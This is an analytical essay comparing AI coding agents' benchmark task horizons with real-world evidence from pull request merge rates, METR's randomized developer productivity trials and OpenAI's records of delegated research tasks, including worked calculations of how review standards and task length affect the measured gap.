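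The study by Watanabe and colleagues has the best comparison group because it compares pull requests from the same developers on the same projects. Its seven-point gap suggests that in early 2025, maintainers accepted Claude Code's pull requests somewhat less often than the same developers' own work. But the tasks differed. Nearly 19% of the Claude Code pull requests the researchers classified involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and the typical Claude Code pull request added twice as many lines (48 against 24). The researchers also dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests they couldn't match.

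### What happens before a pull request exists

Public data include only work that reaches a pull request, and agents open pull requests at different stages. According to Logicstar, Codex opens one only after its user approves the work, while Copilot opens a draft without asking. Bad attempts that Codex users discard therefore leave no public trace, but Copilot's bad attempts count as failures.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2025, the merge rate was 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Excluding draft pull requests raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%. The rate without drafts isn't a fair measure of Copilot either, since a draft that is never finished may well be a failed attempt.

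Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks. Half of the results are poor, so she deletes them and does the work herself. She opens pull requests for the other 50, and maintainers merge 40. The merge rate is 80%, but the agent has succeeded at only 40 of the 100 tasks:

success rate = share of attempts that become pull requests × merge rate = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

If the tool had opened a draft for every attempt, the same work would have produced a merge rate of 40%. The calculation treats every merge as a success and everything else as a failure, but both assumptions can be wrong. If the developer had repaired 10 of the 40 merged changes, the agent would have completed only 30 tasks unaided. If maintainers had turned down five good changes for reasons unrelated to the code, five more would count as successes.

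On tasks of the same length, the difference between 80% and 40% is 1.8 logits. At an illustrative slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, that equals three doublings of the horizon, or about 11 months of progress in a forecast with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The choice of tasks also biases the merge rate, either up or down. Developers who delegate only tasks they expect the agent to complete will raise the rate. But because an attempt takes so little effort, they may also try tasks they would never have done by hand, or start several attempts at the same task and keep the best. If every attempt opens a pull request, this lowers the rate.

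Some of the agents' work never goes through a pull request. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, compared the agents visible in pull requests with those visible in commits (saved changes to the code) and found little overlap. The pull requests mostly added features, while the commits were mostly maintenance.

### Merged, but edited or unreviewed

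A benchmark scores the agent's unedited work, while a merged pull request may include a person's corrections. Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unrevised if it was merged with only its original commit. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones were unrevised. So 46% of all Claude Code pull requests, merged or not, were accepted without revision, compared with 53% of the human ones. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code pull requests needed a bug fix.

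The 46% is closer than the 84% merge rate to what a benchmark measures, but it doesn't fully separate the agent's work from the developer's. The agent may have made some of the later commits itself after a reviewer's comment, and a change counts as unrevised even if a developer corrected the code before opening the pull request.

Many merges also happen without a visible review. Amplifying looked at 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 44.3% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change on GitHub. Claude Code had the highest merge rate of any agent in Amplifying's data and the lowest share of reviewed merges, at 33.3%. These shares are rough, and Claude Code's was 44.4% in a later Amplifying sample. When nobody else reviews a pull request, its author may still have read the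 code carefully, but the code hasn't had the independent review that maintainers gave in METR's studies.

Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 75.3% of human pull requests in popular repositories, compared with 58.2% of agents' pull requests. A merge is therefore weaker evidence of quality than METR's human review, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Time to merge is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the 2025 data, the median was 18 minutes for Codex, 3.9 hours for people and 17.2 hours for Copilot. Codex's changes may have been easy to approve, but its users had also already approved them once. When Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developers, the difference was small, at 1.23 hours with Claude Code and 1.04 hours without.

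### Rejected for reasons other than the code

Merge rates can also make agents look worse than they are. Ehsani and colleagues read 562 of 600 rejected agent pull requests; the rest were no longer accessible. Nobody engaged with 228 of them before they closed, and another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests. Faults in the code, including failed automated checks, accounted for 133, or about a quarter. Some of the unanswered pull requests may also have had bad code, so the true share could be higher.

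*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) excluded pull requests with no human comments and found a larger share. Of 353 rejections, 35.7% showed a failure by the agent, 31.2% involved the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason. In the Claude Code study, 59 of the 92 rejections had no explanation. Another five of the 92 existed only to trigger automated checks, so nobody had meant to merge them.

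Merge rates depend heavily on a project's attitude to agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) groups agents' fixes for performance problems by the share of agents' earlier pull requests that the repository had merged. Maintainers accepted 33% of the fixes in repositories that had merged at most 40% of the earlier pull requests, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. Projects that accept more may simply give agents easier work or better instructions. But among the Copilot fixes that people closed without comment, the merged and rejected ones were similar in size of change and length of description, while the merged ones came from repositories that had accepted more agent work before.

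### Do larger changes fail more often?

Larger agent pull requests are merged less often, but the size difference between merged and unmerged ones is modest. Ehsani and colleagues compared every merged pull request with every unmerged one and found a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for lines changed. If someone picks one of each at random, the unmerged one changes more lines about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For files changed, the figure is about 55%.

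Other sources also report lower merge rates for larger changes. A study by Destefanis and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found this for all the agents. Logicstar reports a slight decline in merge rates as the number of files grows.

This is only weak evidence about longer tasks. The number of lines changed is a poor measure of the time a person would need, since a bug that takes a day to find may take three lines to fix. The size of a change also depends on the agent. If it solves a short task with 400 lines of clumsy code, the rejection counts against large changes. Earlier studies found that human pull requests are also more likely to be merged when they are small and localized, so part of the decline is not specific to agents. If developers discard failed attempts at long tasks before opening a pull request, the public data will understate how much success falls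 with length.

### What a usable calibration would need

To correct a benchmark score, researchers would need a record of every task people gave the agent, including abandoned attempts and the edits people made. They would also need to know how long each task takes a person, and have human changes of the same kind from the same projects as a baseline. They would have to follow the merged code long enough to count changes that were later reverted.

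*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest on the first point. It collects 363,624 tasks that people gave to agents on GitHub's own platform, up to September 2026. The dataset covers 40,565 public repositories, includes failed sessions, and records the agent's prompts and actions step by step. It also links tasks to 317,878 pull requests. Subtracting pull requests from tasks doesn't give the number of failures, because people can also start a task from an existing pull request. Copilot carried out nearly all the sessions. The dataset has no matched human group, and it leaves out the commits, so it is hard to tell how much people edited the agents' code.

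*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) tracks edits better. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with agents and records who wrote each line. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. People deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it themselves. This share of lines isn't a success rate, because an agent may write 200 lines, replace them with 100 better ones and complete the task.

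The SWE-chat sessions come from early adopters who chose to share their logs, and abandoned sessions may be missing. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and left unrecorded, counting those as zero would lower the average to 51.2.

Watanabe and colleagues used matching to set a human baseline. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) instead compares merge rates within the same repository and adjusts for the size and month of the pull request. This removes differences between projects but still leaves out the attempts that developers discarded.

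Evidence on what happens after the merge is somewhat reassuring. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often. A study cited in *Will It Survive?* (2026) counted follow-up commits over 90 days and found that no agent's code needed more of them than people's code did, although Devin's pull requests were reverted more often. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that such results depend on choices like how long researchers track the code, which ranges from three days to at least five months in published studies.

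None of these datasets records how long the tasks would have taken a person. Researchers could estimate this from the issue and the final change, much as annotators estimated times for the issues in SWE-bench Verified. AgentLogs would be the obvious dataset to try this on, because it includes the prompts for tasks that failed.

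## Why did developers save less time than the horizons suggested?

Merge rates don't show how much of a developer's time each change took. METR measured that time in a randomized trial in early 2025 and found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a 50% task horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks took people about that long. In August 2025, METR suggested that test-only scoring might explain part of this apparent contradiction.

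### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real issues to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR asked them to split up jobs of more than two hours. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

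The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. They reported their own working time, including any changes they made after another developer had reviewed the code. The researchers then fitted this equation:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F

T is the time an issue took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise. Including F adjusts for how hard each issue was. The effect of AI on working time is e^β − 1, an increase of 19% with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The difference between the raw averages is larger, at 34%, because the issues with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder. The slowdown doesn't seem to be a result of using self-reported times, since the lengths of the screen recordings gave nearly the same figure.

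The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, economists forecast a 39% saving and machine learning specialists forecast 38%.

### Finishing alone and finishing faster

A task horizon measures whether an agent can finish a task alone, while the trial measured whether a person finishes sooner with AI. Autocomplete can't finish any task alone but may still save typing. An agent that solves half of all hour-long tasks can slow a developer down if the developer has to read every attempt to find out which ones worked. Failed attempts lower an agent's measured horizon, but the horizon doesn't include the time a developer would spend reviewing them.

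The developers in the trial could also ignore the AI. If the tools had been useless and the developers had known it, issues where AI was allowed would have taken as long as issues where it wasn't. Benchmarks that overrate agents can therefore explain why the developers weren't faster, but the developers would have been slower only if they also kept using tools that slowed them down.

### What slowed the developers down?

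Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI. The developers' forecasts were still somewhat informative, since AI didn't slow them down on issues where they expected it to cut their time by a third or more. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have accepted working somewhat more slowly because it was easier.

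Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. They knew things about familiar code that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with old data. In contrast, one developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved three hours.

This familiarity also complicates the comparison with horizons, because METR measures horizons by how long tasks take outsiders. On METR's code, outsiders were so much slower than maintainers that a one-hour horizon would be only 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time. If the same gap applied in the trial, an agent should fail most of the issues. Yet on the 18 issues that METR reused in August 2025, the agent passed the tests about as often as its horizon would predict from the maintainers' times. Those issues were short and had good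 tests, so the other issues in the trial may have been harder for an agent.

High standards and unreliable AI output both added work. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the 44 usable recordings of work on issues where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. After a colleague's review, they spent an average of 15 minutes making changes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

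The evidence that inexperience caused the slowdown is weak. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, but after publication a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience. Including that person reduces the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero. Becker and colleagues warn that all such comparisons within the trial rest on small samples.

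### How much can scoring explain?

A simple time budget can separate the effect of scoring from the rest. Suppose a developer tries an agent once on every issue, repairs the changes that pass the tests, and does the others again by hand:

expected time = C + p · R + (1 − p) · T

The agent saves time only if C < p · (T − R), where T is the time an issue takes by hand, p is the share of attempts that pass the tests, R is the time it takes to repair a passing change, and C is the time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing.

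METR's August 2025 study gives 78 minutes for T, 38% for p and 26 minutes for R, but C has to be a guess. Reviewing and waiting took 13% of the time in the recordings, or about 12 minutes of a 90-minute issue. Adding 8 minutes for prompting brings C to 20 minutes.

| Assumption | C | Expected time | Change from 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing changes need no repair | 20 min | 68 min | −12% |
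| Passing changes need 26 minutes of repair | 20 min | 78 min | 0% |
| Same repair, but more prompting, waiting and reviewing | 35 min | 93 min | +20% |
| Developer also repairs failed changes, at 48 minutes each | 20 min | 60 min | −24% |

The test results, taken at face value, imply a 12% time saving, but the repairs use up all of it. Test-only scoring could therefore explain why the developers didn't get faster, but not why they got slower. To reach the trial's 19% slowdown, they would have had to spend about 35 minutes per issue on prompting, waiting and reviewing. Repeated attempts could take that long, as one developer reported wasting at least an hour on a single issue before starting again by hand. This calculation may overstate the effect of scoring, because the recorded reviewing time already includes some repair work.

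The last row shows the expected result if METR's repair estimates were right for all the agent's changes. The 48 minutes is calculated from METR's averages for all the changes and for those that passed. Repairing everything would have been quicker than starting again, and the developers would have saved a quarter of their time. The estimates are probably too low for real work, because METR's researchers could compare the agent's code with a finished human version, while a developer first has to work out what is wrong.

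The same budget limits how much time a better agent can save. If every attempt passed the tests but needed 26 minutes of repair, an issue would take 46 minutes, a saving of 41%. A longer horizon would then save no more time on issues of this length unless review and repair also got faster. The developer could still gain by giving the agent longer tasks or by working on something else while it runs.

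### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
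| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, though both intervals include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

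Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an overall saving of 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first 70, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks never enter the trial.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One participant didn't complete any of the tasks assigned without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The change from a slowdown to a speedup therefore can't be attributed entirely to better models, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. A participant in the first trial had already written, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals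 study*, that a slowdown was believable with the early 2025 models but much less so with later ones.

In February, METR was still considering several new designs, including running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same task. It could also have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

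METR later piloted a version of the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further), and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI. METR also measured success by how fast the script runs, which doesn't show whether a maintainer would accept the code.

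### Time savings estimated from transcripts

In February, METR (2026) also published a note by Amy Deng on a method that needs fewer resources because it uses records of ordinary work. She analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members who had used the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

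Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. People use agents where they expect them to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done. The staff also knew their own specialities, so they would have needed less time than a generic experienced engineer. The language model's estimate was higher than the human estimate in most of the 34 cases that had both.

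People also do work with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. Deng had one staff member's estimates for eight pull requests, and work that person wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. If that work had no value, a fourfold time saving would shrink to about 2.1-fold. Epoch AI similarly treats its estimates of time saved on OpenAI's Codex repository as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

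The method can also miss some of the work that test-only scoring leaves out. If someone spends 20 minutes reading the agent's code without typing a message, that time may not count. The person with the highest time savings also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main sessions. Savings from running several agents at once would hardly show up in a trial where people complete one issue at a time.

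### What other evidence from 2026 shows

Developers report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times faster. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The median respondent also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the respondents were different people doing different work. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

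Company data suggest that some of the time developers save becomes extra work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of coding, project tasks and calendars from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the firms may differ in other ways. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's trials measured only the time of the developer who made the change, so they wouldn't include any extra time reviewers spent because of agents.

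## What do AI companies' records of delegated work show?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, the coding agents its researchers used completed without help about 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimate comes from one of the first large records of work that people gave agents as part of their own jobs, a record that includes failed attempts that would never reach a public repository. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do.

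### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI first published success rates in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). The rates cover most of the coding agent use in its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An agentic AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time they would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

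A classifier can judge work that has no tests, but only if the outcome leaves some evidence. A crash is evidence that a program failed, but a misread experiment may go unnoticed for weeks. The success rates could therefore be too high for work where mistakes are hard to see.

The 46% comes from a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

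| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method by then, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the ones from September.

A task that needed even one correction doesn't count as a success here, which makes the success rate much lower. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, and both methods count interventions the same way, agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks when successes with interventions are included.

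METR's agents get no help either, so the unassisted rate is the better match for a task horizon. But benchmark tasks come with complete instructions. A researcher who types a one-line request and later adds a detail she forgot presumably counts as intervening, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### Good at watching, weak at core code

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unassisted at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% as failures, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. The two kinds of task may also differ in length,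 which could explain part of the 54-point difference.

Researchers also complained about "AI slop", meaning careless or low-quality output, and about the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Very little of what the agents wrote in the September data was high-level planning.

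The agents were still useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if attempts are cheap and failures are easy to spot.

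Some evidence of their usefulness doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI reported that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels. Attendance also fell at the office hours where several teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although available computing power had also grown a lot.

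### Can agents do tasks that take a few days?

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds much more capable than a system that, two months later, fails more than half of all two-to-four-hour tasks.

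The two statements are compatible, because "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate. People directing the agent may also correct it along the way, and well-defined tasks are easier than the full range of work that researchers hand over. A logistic curve through the two October rates predicts about 17% unassisted success on tasks of 24 working hours. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests that agents could complete some three-day tasks alone while failing most of them. Treating "a few days" as a 50% task horizon would overstate the unassisted horizon about elevenfold.

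### What Google and Anthropic have published

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its model of that name, gives a similar picture in general terms. Google found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated, but people remained involved, and it found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

Naam also uses figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. His ratios imply that Google's agents have an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes on internal work, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's. These horizons are his benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours divided by his ratios of 177 for Google and 133 for OpenAI.

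Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which it put at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because it measures a share of work, it can't be converted into a success rate. An agent could lead a quarter of the work because it rarely fails, or because people give it many tasks and tolerate the failures.

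### Naam's comparison

Naam had already argued against a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). In November, he compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with three benchmark or forecast horizons, including one from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

| Horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
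|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for matched models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark estimate for the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

If the internal horizons are the same in every row, the benchmark estimates for the matched models are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The estimate for the best models is four times higher. The first row is the fairer comparison because it compares each company's models with that company's own records.

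A constant 33-fold discount would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported from METR's November update. A 133-fold discount would mean seven doublings, or about 25 months. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

### Checking the OpenAI horizon

OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check. The calculation below places each band at the geometric mean of its limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits a logistic curve through both points, much as METR does with many more tasks.

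| Success rates used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March, as published | 51 min | 13 min |
| October, as published | 2.2 hours | 16 min |
| October, with 32% instead of 35% for the longer tasks | 2.3 hours | 28 min |
| October, if one task in five was impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 min |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and would lower his multiple for OpenAI from 33 to about 24. But a curve with two parameters can always fit two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% horizon is also far shorter than the shortest tasks in the two bands. Lowering one success rate by three percentage points almost doubles the 80% horizon but hardly changes the 50% horizon.

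The 50% horizon is therefore a better basis for comparison. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues reportedly put this horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours, for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. That is 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records, or a little over four doublings. The gap is smaller than Naam's but more than twice the sevenfold discount METR found when maintainers reviewed patches.

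The choice of success rate also affects how fast the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the calculation above, the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced nearly fourfold growth over the same period. The gap therefore grew by roughly half at 50% success and tripled at 80%.

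The tripling is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled about every six months, nearly as fast as the 50% horizon.

### Is the benchmark side reliable?

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that his benchmark horizons rest on a poor proxy. He reconstructed them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. Such a conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon to find how the two are related, then estimates other models' horizons from their scores. Because horizons grow exponentially with the score, a small error in the score can change the estimated horizon by a large factor.

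METR's reported measurement supports the estimate for OpenAI's models. In 2025, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, slightly above the 6.6 hours implied by Naam's ratio. So if anything, the index made his multiple for OpenAI too low.

The 26.7-hour figure for the best models is much less certain. By the same rule, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, or roughly three to four working weeks. A conversion based on METR's older suite would have to extrapolate far beyond the 16 hours up to which that suite was reliable.

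### Are other companies ahead?

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' records are weak evidence about the best agents. This could matter for the 133-fold and 177-fold ratios, which compare the two companies' records with the best models from any company. It matters much less for the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, because a company with weaker models also gets a lower benchmark horizon.

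Anthropic could still have a smaller gap between benchmarks and real work, but it hasn't published the records needed to check. Naam criticises the company for this, and for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought forward its forecast of AI that outperforms human researchers because of that assessment, but a faster pace of research doesn't show how often agents finish delegated tasks.

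### Impossible tasks and insider time

The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is actually a hardware fault, or to confirm an effect that doesn't exist. METR's tasks have been screened much more carefully, and most have been completed by at least one person.

Impossible tasks affect the horizons at high success rates most. If a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Under that assumption, removing the impossible tasks from the October data would raise the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes and lower Naam's 33-fold ratio to about 9. One in five is only an illustration, because the actual share is unknown. People who automate a job also have to deal with its impossible tasks, and an agent that spends a day on one without reporting the problem has failed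 in a way that matters.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR measures how long skilled outsiders take, and on a few of METR's own issues they took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own staff would need, a two-hour task in its records could take 10 hours or more on METR's scale. This difference alone would reduce the 33-fold ratio to between 2 and 7. It wouldn't make the agents any more useful to OpenAI, though, because the company needs them for work its own staff already know how to do.

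### People delegate different work as models improve

OpenAI warns that better models may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. They may have learned which tasks agents do well. Between January and August, agents' work on monitoring training runs grew notably. Suppose agents worked only on monitoring, where they succeeded 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeeded 25% of the time. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the models.

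Researchers also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which has the opposite effect. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human corrects for the extra length, but not for tasks of the same length becoming vaguer or more difficult.

Suppose that in March, 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks were routine, with 25% success, and the rest were hard, with 15% success. The overall rate would be 23%. If success later rose to 60% on routine tasks and 32% on hard ones, but half the tasks were now hard, the overall rate would be 46%. With the original mix it would have been 54%, so the overall rate would understate the models' progress. The gap between these records and benchmarks could then appear to widen even if agents were improving as fast on any fixed set of real tasks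 as on benchmarks.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving its newest agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the code and data as they were then.

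## Does the gap grow with the length of the task?

No published study has had reviewers grade agents' work on both short and long tasks under the same conditions, so forecasters have to assume how the gap changes with task length. The share of test-passing work that would also survive review may be the same at every length, or it may fall as tasks get longer. If the share is constant, correcting for review moves the forecast dates later but doesn't change how fast horizons grow. If it falls, the correction shortens a week-long horizon by a larger fraction than an hour-long one, so horizons also grow more slowly.

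The indirect evidence suggests that the gap grows somewhat with task length when agents write large programs without review, and much less when people or other agents check the work along the way.

### A falling share can leave the discount unchanged

The accepted share can fall with length even if the horizon discount stays the same. Take an agent with a test horizon of one hour, an illustrative slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, and reviewers whose standards cost it one logit at every task length:

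| Task length | Success by tests | Success by review | Share of passing work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 55% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 27% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 10% | 43% |

The accepted share drops from 72% to 43%, but the discount is a factor of about 3.2 for this agent. It is the same for any other agent with the same slope, even one with a horizon of 100 hours. The discount grows only if the loss in logits is larger on longer tasks.

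OpenAI's records of delegated work provide a crude check. In October 2026, unassisted success was 0.46 logits lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks, a doubling of length. On METR's suite, success falls by about 0.56 logits per doubling for GPT-5 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the gap grew with task length, success should fall more steeply in real use than on tests, but these slopes are about the same. However, the check covers only one doubling and compares different models, and OpenAI's March figures give a steeper slope of 0.69.

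### Why the loss might grow

A longer task probably has more requirements that the tests don't check, such as following the project's naming rules. If there are n of them and the agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is:

chance of meeting all n = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, the chance of meeting every requirement is 90% for two requirements, 60% for ten and 13% for forty. Even an agent that passed every test would fail review more often than not on a task with 14 such requirements. If each hour of work added one requirement, the agent's 50% horizon under review would be at most about 13 hours.

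Halving the failure rate per requirement, from 5% to 2.5%, doubles that limit to about 27 hours. The discount therefore grows over time only if agents reduce these failures more slowly than they extend their test horizons. Failures may also cluster, since an agent that ignores the project's style guide breaks many rules at once, while one that follows it may break none. The chance of a clean result would then fall much more slowly as n increases.

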